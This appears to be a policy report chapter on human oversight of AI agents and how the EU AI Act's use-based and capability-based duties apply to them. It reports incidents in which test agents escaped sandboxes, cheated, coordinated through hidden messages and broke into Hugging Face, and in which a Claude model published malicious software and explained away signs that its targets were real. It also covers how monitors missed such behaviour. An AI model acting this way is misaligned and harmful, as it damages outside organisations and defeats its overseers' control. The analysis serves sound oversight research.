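Supervisors' attention may fade very quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks shown on screen. The participants left 43 of 71 of these hidden defects uncorrected, and in 34 of those 43 cases they were confident that the code met the requirements. They dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One regular AI user told the researchers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." These samples are small, but a more capable agent will fail visibly less often, so its supervisor will have fewer reminders to look closely.

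In the heart-sound experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants reported the AI's declining accuracy unprompted, although by the end every recommendation was wrong. Half of the participants had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, but this did not improve their results. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because the researchers had told them it was 96% accurate.

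Less checking is not always a lapse, however. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Even for a reviewer who catches every error, full checking saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. Below that rate, a sensible person would stop reading every line.

### More output than reviewers can read

In June 2025 a software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review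 fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. By the end there were 310, and people reviewed about 211 and skipped 99. The company's staff were reviewing more pull requests than before, but the number that no human had reviewed grew ninefold.

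The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The automated reviewers may have done the job well, or the problems may take longer to appear.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, even for code that showed no sign of AI use.

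Thorough checking takes time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend 10.8 minutes on each of 33 changes. If the number of changes doubles to 66, the reviewer has about five and a half minutes for each.

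This problem depends on the employer's choices as well as on the technology. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers used AI more, but found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases. Their estimates of that gain were imprecise. The company could have assigned more reviewers or accepted slower growth. Using AI to help review code does not obviously remove the difficulty either, according to a survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read.

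### Work beyond the reviewer's expertise

More skilled programmers were much better at supervising the coding agent. Those who called themselves beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents did not help. If all of them wrongly overturned 2% of correct work, an advanced programmer would fix more errors than they introduced when the agent erred more than 3.4% of the time, and a beginner only when it erred more than 10.7% of the time. When an agent takes on harder work, an advanced programmer can perform more like a beginner. The reviewer may then introduce more errors than they fix, even if the agent's error rate has not changed.

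Better systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones do not seem to be easier to see. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of failures the user gave no sign of a problem. When they replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still of this invisible kind. Some users may have noticed a mistake and said nothing, so the 79% figure probably overstates how many they missed.

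Practice with AI seems to help people check its work. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 22.1% of the failures that the most fluent users met were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least fluent. But the most fluent users met failures in 64% of cases, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The overall gap is therefore smaller, at about 14 invisible failures per 100 cases for the most fluent users and 21 for the least fluent.

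A clearer display may not make up for missing expertise. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who checked a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The added confidence could make oversight worse if it leads reviewers to stop looking sooner.

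### Actions that finish first

Suppose the shop's coding agent from the earlier example starts deleting order records at 50 a second, and the person on duty needs a minute to read the alert, understand it and press stop. The agent can delete 3,000 records in that time. If the shop has only 2,000, the agent deletes them all in 40 seconds, so a backup would be more useful than the stop button.

Anthropic describes a near miss of this kind. In a long session inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

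Many organisations avoid the problem by keeping their agents' work short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. The growth did not jump when new models came out, so users' habits probably explain much of it.

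Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its interface for outside developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. A supervisor who had to approve only irreversible actions would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. This would work only if software could reliably identify irreversible actions in advance.

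### How people supervise agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Like a low override rate, this does not prove carelessness, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. But Anthropic thinks many people click without reading, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, but people evidently engage when they have one substantial thing to judge instead of dozens of small ones.

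A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. In earlier data, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. In Baum and Laux's terms, people replace a gate with a switch. The Decoder was more skeptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The figures are not enough to settle the matter, because an interruption shows that somebody was watching but not that they stepped in at the right moment. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. They also supervised harder work less,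 with some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, instead of asking the user each time. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 commands that it had let through, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A full comparison would also need to include how often each blocked a safe command. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap. Anthropic still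 recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These are one company's figures about its own product, and software engineers are unusually well placed to judge an agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that nearly all the experimental evidence it uses on oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

### Checks that improve with the system

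The best argument against pessimism is that people need not check everything themselves. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies that each step follows from the ones before. People can trust the result even if the proof is too long or difficult to read and they do not trust whoever wrote it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A more capable system can produce harder proofs without making the check any weaker.

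Few other tasks allow such certainty, but an imperfect check can still make a reviewer useful again. Suppose software flags 80% of the errors made by the better system in the first example, along with 2% of its correct results. Out of 10,000 decisions, it flags 40 of the 50 errors and 199 correct results. The reviewer reads only these 239, of which about 17% are wrong, far above the break-even point of 3.2%. At the same rates as before, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and spoils 4 correct results, so the total falls from 50 to 30. When the same person read all 10,000 decisions, it rose to 219. (As under the recruiter's selective scheme, the GDPR would still restrict the 9,761 decisions that nobody read.)

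The software has to be selective about which results it flags. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that when the event being detected is rare, a small loss of precision can produce many false alerts. If the software flagged 15% of correct results, only 2.6% of the flagged cases would be wrong, and the reviewer would again do harm.

AI can already find mistakes that people then confirm. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. Judging about five possible mistakes per paper is much easier than searching the whole paper. But in a separate test, the checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, so a paper with no flags could still contain mistakes.

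The reviewer's skill still matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a scheme for American food assistance in which AI flags 80% of detectable payment errors and staff correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. In one version, staff also do ordinary reviews of cases the AI has not flagged. Those reviews can catch errors the AI missed, but nobody rechecks flagged cases, so mishandling a flag does more harm than the AI missing an error.

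A large advantage of an automated check over a human reviewer is that a company can improve it everywhere at once. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with artificial examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But the check's weaknesses are also the same everywhere. A checker built on the same model as the system it checks may share that system's mistakes. If it cannot detect 25 of the 50 errors, running it ten times will not find them.

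How much software can check depends on whether the task has an answer that something other than opinion can confirm:

| Task | What software can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every logical step | Whether the formal statement is the intended theorem |
| Computer code | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what the customer needs |
| Figures in a financial summary | Whether they match the published accounts | Whether they are the right figures to compare |
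| An agent's commands | Whether a command looks destructive or exceeds its permissions | Whether the task justifies the risk |
| Ranking job applicants | Whether a CV lists a required qualification | Who would do the job best |

Code, which is in the middle of this table, shows that a partial check can make a reviewer less careful about what it does not cover. In Dissanayake's experiment, the hidden defects that people missed had all passed the automatic checks. Many participants handed the code over even though the instructions had explained that those checks covered only basic functions.

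Hiring and lending decisions are even harder to check, because no program can verify that one applicant deserved the job or loan more than another. A chart of rejection rates like the one described earlier can show a suspicious pattern, but a person has to decide whether it is unfair. The AI Act requires human oversight for these uses, which are among the tasks where more capable systems help the overseer least.

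## Does use-case risk fit general-purpose systems?

The European Commission put hiring and lending on its proposed list of high-risk uses in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Developers then usually built each system for one task. A single model can now do thousands, and critics doubt that a list of uses is still the right basis for requiring human oversight.

### Why regulate uses?

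A program that compares two faces does little harm when it unlocks a phone, but if police use it to pick out a suspect, a false match can put an innocent person in jail. An inspector who examined only the program could not tell how it would be used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this argument about language models in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive email that a shop will send from one that a fraudster will send, because the dangerous part may be a link that the fraudster adds later.

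Weak systems can also ruin lives. A duty that applied only to models trained with at least 10^25 operations would not have covered MIDAS, Michigan's fraud detection system. This is a strong reason to keep the list of high-risk uses, but it is not a reason to avoid adding other duties for capable models.

The organisation that uses a system usually knows most about the people it affects. A welfare office, unlike the model's developer, can find out whether claimants who lose a payment will still be able to pay their rent. The AI Act makes some use of this knowledge. Uuk reports that from December 2027, certain deployers of listed systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. But a deployer can know the setting and still not understand the system, as happened with OQ's bank.

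Capability is hard to measure, but an official can learn what a single-purpose product is for from its brochure. Regulating by use largely loses this advantage when the product is a general assistant.

Most uses of powerful models are also harmless. If a law required a person to check everything a frontier assistant produced, 100 million conversations a day at one minute each would require more than 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most of them would be reading harmless material such as recipes and holiday plans. This is a good objection to requiring human overseers for every capable model, but a poor one to making the developer test the model and repair its faults, because the cost of that work does not rise with each conversation.

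### What a list misses

Suppose a model sometimes confuses the day and the month in a date. The holiday planner books the wrong week, the CV tool reports false gaps in people's employment, the credit scorer counts on-time payments as late, and the coding agent deletes the wrong backup. Article 14 requires human oversight only for the CV tool and the credit scorer, and four companies may each have to discover the same fault. The best defence of this approach is that the developer should find the fault in the model, while a lender and an employer need a separate, extra check because their mistakes deny people loans and jobs.

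Legislators also had to write the list in advance. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Parliament and the Council would have to pass new legislation to cover a dangerous use in any other area. But with a list, a bank can find out whether Article 14 will apply before it buys a system. A duty to oversee "any risky use" would cover more, but companies would learn what it meant only when an authority or a court told them.

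Agents raise a different problem because they choose their steps while running, after the provider has stated the system's purpose. The office agent told to "sort out the warehouse vacancy" can move from booking a room to ranking applicants in one afternoon. An employer can prevent this by denying the agent access to applicants' files, as long as the agent stays within its permissions.

Finally, some harms fall outside every listed use. A large cyberattack can happen without a decision about a job, a loan or a benefit, and the attacker's model may have started with a harmless task. Several cases of this kind became public in the summer of 2026.

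### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

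The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had collaborated and around 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

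The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar exercises, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment had been set up wrongly and had a live connection. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

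A wrong setting cannot explain every case of unauthorised action by a model. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Would Article 14 have applied?

Article 14 would not have covered any of these cases, even if the high-risk duties had already begun, because testing a model's hacking skills is not a listed use. Classification depends on intended purpose, so the damage the agents might have done does not affect it.

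The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This covers most of the runs, but it fits GPT-5.6 Sol badly because OpenAI had already released that model. The other model that OpenAI (2026) named was more capable and had not been released. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape well. The British test comes closer because its internet connection was deliberate.

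So legislators would have had to add security testing to the list and also remove the exemption to bring these tests under Article 14, because the exemption would otherwise still have covered most of the runs. The exemption has a good reason, since a developer has to run a model to learn what it does, but it makes sense only if tests stay inside the laboratory.

### Could a person have stopped the agents?

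People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, and cleared the message board without understanding what it was. The leaders of that response did not know the significance of what the first team had seen, and the tests resumed. Agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its side, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, on 19 July.

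Nobody could have supervised these agents by reading everything they wrote. METR and Redwood counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, which would take one person about five working weeks to read at ten seconds each. But OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, and had not switched it on for these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A competent person with that warning and the authority to halt the tests could probably have prevented the break-in.

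OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is now their default, unlike the recruiter with 63 seconds per file, who needs a reason to intervene. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but it suits a situation in which waiting is dangerous and stopping does little more than delay the work.

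The company's eventual aim is for severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human action, but it also writes that AI systems must "always remain under meaningful human control". These aims need not conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows an automatic shutdown to be under human control if it responds to the right reasons and someone understands it and is accountable for it.

The simplest way to prevent the Anthropic incidents would have been to check before the tests that the machines were offline. Once the tests were running, each attack involved 10 to 34 hours of work without human input. In the Mythos 5 case, the model looked for money to buy a phone number that it needed to open an email account. A person watching would probably have become suspicious, as Anthropic suggests.

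However, someone would have had to be watching the right run. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six contained an attack. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Automated monitoring could have narrowed the search, depending on the monitor. When Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records, its new ones that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Another, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims that everything was simulated led it to the same conclusion.

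Articles 14 and 26 call for competent overseers and a means of stopping the system. These would have been useful at both companies, and OpenAI's new rules provide something similar. In these cases, the problem with the oversight duty is more what triggers it than what it requires.

### Do the capability-based duties reach them?

The EU's Code of Practice lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the four risks that developers should examine, and Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it. In that respect, the second tier is meant to cover these incidents.

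But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Read literally, the definition leaves the most dangerous model involved outside the tier. The Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and that building prototypes is part of developing the products OpenAI sells. It has already questioned both companies about the incidents, so it evidently does not consider them beyond its authority.

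Anthropic's cases fit more easily, because three of the four models were versions of models it put into production. The cases also show how much the second tier depends on testing. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment (behaviour its developers did not want) this severe. It found the January incident only in August, and a duty to report incidents without undue delay cannot help until somebody notices them.

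The same evidence also gives some support to use-based rules, because it shows that the setting matters a great deal. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

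It does not explain everything, though. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Anthropic similarly first blamed the test set-up, but further analysis showed that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and to pursue the task recklessly. A model may carry such a tendency from one use to another, and no list of uses describes it.

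A capability threshold does not describe the risk either. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models correctly said each time that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. If Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5, a rule based on capability would treat the two alike, although Mythos 5 was much more dangerous in this test.

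### Who wants what

The Commission defends the Act as it stands. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, praised the law in the autumn as a strong basis for dealing with the problems AI agents cause. She has also warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are likely to recur.

The Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics group go further, arguing that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they would let lower-risk applications develop faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission's news page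 calls a joint statement by the two groups unusual.

The "or" in the advisers' wording could make a large difference. The coding agent that works overnight on a shop's live servers is highly autonomous and can do things that are hard to undo, so it would qualify without appearing in Annex III. The advisers still call their approach risk-based and want to keep and enforce the existing law, so they are adding to the use-based model. Their wording would not clearly have helped Hugging Face, because a test inside a laboratory is not a deployment in the usual sense.

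Governments that want an international agreement have focused on the models. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and possibly a new international body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. They also insisted that AI remain under human direction and control. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The leaders cited models that had escaped from safety tests. If governments make more testing compulsory, they will also have to make the tests secure.

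France hosted its own meeting in November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with methods that keep pace with the models' capabilities. This approach is also based on capability, and it leaves open who should supervise a particular use.

Companies have argued for both approaches. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged the US Senate in 2023 to regulate specific uses rather than the technology itself. Both positions suited the companies, since they would have placed much of the burden on customers. Frontier developers have sounded different since the summer's incidents. Anthropic supports coordinated, verifiable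 pacing of frontier development, and OpenAI says it will slow its own work when safeguards fall behind.

Civil society groups differ mainly in which harms they emphasise. EDRi's campaign to preserve Article 22 of the GDPR focuses on people denied jobs or loans by automated decisions. The organisations behind November's open letter to EU leaders are more worried about frontier models. They want the Commission to use all its powers against developers, up to removing a model from the market, and they back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

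Narayanan and Kapoor's argument favours regulating uses. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for rules on the models, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to contain once a model has spread. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulators focus on the companies developing the most advanced AI, perhaps identified by their research spending. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for this last view, because OpenAI's prototype had no listed use and was never for sale, but it always belonged to a company that regulators could find.

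### What two tiers leave uncovered

The second tier added to the Act addresses many of the objections to a list of uses. Four examples show how far it addresses them, assuming the postponed high-risk duties have begun.

| What goes wrong | Human oversight under Article 14? | Capability-based duties under Article 55? |
|---|---|---|
| A weak model wrongly refuses someone a loan | Yes | No |
| A coding agent built on a frontier model deletes a shop's orders | Normally no | Yes, for the developer, but nobody has to be able to stop the agent |
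| A released model breaks into another company during a test | No | Yes |
| A prototype that will never be released does the same | No | Doubtful |

The fact that one model serves many purposes is now a much weaker objection to classifying risk by use. The developer has to examine the model, and an employer or bank that gives it a listed use still needs an overseer. The remaining problem is largely enforcement, since employers that use a model this way can be hard to find.

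The second tier also addresses the complaint about harms that belong to no listed use, but only where those harms are very large and come from a model on the market. It therefore leaves out the internal prototype. It also leaves out the shop, because losing its orders could ruin its owner without being a systemic risk to Europe. The Commission could keep extending the list, but a shop's records would fit awkwardly into any of the eight areas, and the same agent might next cause damage in a clinic or a law firm.

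The objection about agents still holds almost entirely. Neither tier makes human oversight depend on how much freedom a customer gives a system, except that Article 14 requires more oversight of autonomous systems that are already high-risk. The shop can let the agent run all night with full access to its records, and neither article requires anyone to monitor it.

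## How could oversight duties follow capability or autonomy?

A duty to supervise the shop's coding agent would need a trigger other than a list of uses, and some existing rules already use one. Canada's federal government bases the human role on how much harm a decision could do. Driving law bases it on whether officials have approved a vehicle to drive itself, and EU law on platform work bases it only on the kind of decision the company is making.

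### Canada's four levels

A federal department in Canada must assign an automated decision system to one of four impact levels before using it. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions have little effect, usually brief and reversible, while Level IV decisions often do lasting, irreversible harm. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene.

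The level comes from a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions worth up to 169 points, of which 107 are for questions about the data and the effects on people. Questions about the system and its algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning, are worth 32 points, or 19%. Level II starts at 26%, so technical features alone cannot raise a system above Level I.

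Points for a model's technical features can still change the oversight duty when a system's score is near a boundary. For example, a benefits system with 80 points scores 47%, which is Level II. If a new model that keeps learning and whose outputs cannot be explained adds eight points, the score rises to 52%, and an official must make every final decision. But a department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards may deduct 15% from its score. That reduces 88 points to about 75, or 44%, and an official no longer has to make every final decision. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know an answer should also choose the option with the lowest score, which gives them a reason not to find out.

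Canada mainly requires departments to reassess a system when they upgrade it. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that improves the analytical capabilities of a system built before April 2020 must treat it as new and bring it under the directive. For a later system, the department must repeat the assessment. This seems sensible, because a better model may do more harm or less. The directive covers only decisions that can affect somebody's rights, privileges or interests, so it would normally exclude a coding agent that maintains a department's servers.

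### When the driver may look away

Driving law reduces the human's duty when a machine proves able to do the job. Under a 2017 German law, described in Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way*, drivers could turn their attention away while an automated system drove, but they remained legally in control. In 2021 Germany allowed driverless vehicles in operating areas approved by state authorities, as the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2021). The Federal Motor Transport Authority checks the vehicle, which must bring itself to a "minimal risk state" if it can continue only by breaking traffic law. A human "technical supervisor", whom Baum and Laux would call a switch, must still be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

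Britain's test for self-driving vehicles combines capability, autonomy and use. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when nobody is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The Secretary of State judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on a dry motorway and fail in a snowy town.

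Under the second part of the UK Act, the person in the driver's seat generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an approved system is driving. The car may signal this person to take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare and keep driving safely during that time. It must also deal safely with a failure to respond. The immunity normally ends when the time to prepare runs out. If nobody in the vehicle can take control, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems.

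A company must also take general responsibility for keeping each approved vehicle up to the standard. So the duty moves to someone who can do something about it, which largely avoids the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Germany's 2017 rule was worse in this respect, because it let drivers stop watching but left them legally in control. (The British scheme is not fully in operation yet. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects that in the second half of 2027.)

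### A human must close the account

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, covers companies such as Uber that assign and manage work through an app. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and to have a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

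This rule requires a human for each closure, even if the software is right 99.9% of the time. "Enough staff" is vague, but it gives an inspector a staffing level to check, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not. If the software proposes 300 closures a day and a fair review takes 20 minutes, the platform needs 100 hours of review a day, or about 14 people working seven hours each. A platform with only two reviewers would find it hard to show that it has enough staff.

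The staff must also be qualified and have special protection against adverse treatment, according to *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. They need that protection because a reviewer who often disagrees with the software takes up the employer's time and money. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of a decision. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where it can't, pay compensation.

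### Stretching the AI Act

None of these laws was written for an agent like the shop's, which could start deleting order records at two in the morning, when nobody is on duty.

The least disruptive option would be to give more weight to the words "level of autonomy" in Article 14(3). A technical standard could require a specific safeguard for each increase in autonomy. For the hiring software described earlier, it might cap the number of rejections a recruiter confirms in a day and require a delay before automatic rejection letters go out. The European Commission could give similar advice in its coming guidelines on the high-risk requirements. The EDPS checklist, which also asks for "fail-safe" processes, offers a possible model.

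Whoever writes the standard must first choose a scale, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, describes several. One runs from systems that automate a single task to systems that perform every task without oversight. An agent with many skills that asks before every command would look fairly autonomous if judged by its range of tasks, but not at all autonomous if judged by its freedom from oversight. A stricter reading of Article 14(3) would not help the shop anyway, because that provision applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

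The Commission could instead add agents to Annex III. It must review the list every year, and it can add uses through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. When it assesses a new use, Article 7 of the Act requires it to consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override it, and how easily its results can be reversed. The Commission can also remove uses from the list and change the conditions for exempting minor tasks.

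The Commission could perhaps use these powers to list coding agents that administer a water company's control servers, because critical infrastructure is one of the eight existing areas, but it could not list agents that administer the shop's servers. If it did list the former, the same agent with the same freedom would need an overseer at the water company but not at the shop. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect public safety, but it does not help the shopkeeper.

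### Levels and certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants to take a consequential step.
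- An observer can watch and use an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

Under their proposal, an independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of its behavior, and the body would run its own tests. Changing the agent's tools could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that can manipulate a database, which closely resembles the shop's case. An agent certified for a test server would need a new certificate before the shop connected it to live orders.

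*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses different levels, based on what an agent may do. At one level the agent needs human approval for each consequential action, at the next it may act alone within set bounds, and at the highest it may also delegate to other agents. This second scheme also keeps autonomy separate from permission, so the shop could let its agent act freely on the test server but require approval for everything it does to the live database.

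A legal duty based on Feng's certificates would have a large gap, because the "user" can be another AI agent. An agent certified at the approver level might get all its approvals from software. The proposed test is also doubtful, because it mostly measures how much help an agent needs, whereas a regulator wants to know how much the agent does without any. Evaluators first let the agent work alone and rate it at the observer level if it succeeds often enough. If it doesn't, they add human help until it does. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and never asks for help or approval would fail the first round, but it would improve once people began approving its steps and might then receive an approver rating.

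Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised. The shop's agent could do far more damage even while asking for approval at every step, if the person approving has stopped reading the requests. A sensible rule would need to depend on both how freely an agent acts and what it can access.

### Approving only what can't be undone

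A law could let an agent take any reversible action and require human approval for the rest. If irreversible actions were as common as Anthropic estimated, an agent that took 2,000 actions a night would need approval about 16 times. The shop's agent would queue the deletion for the owner to review in the morning and carry on with other work. Even with so few requests, the owner might not read each one carefully.

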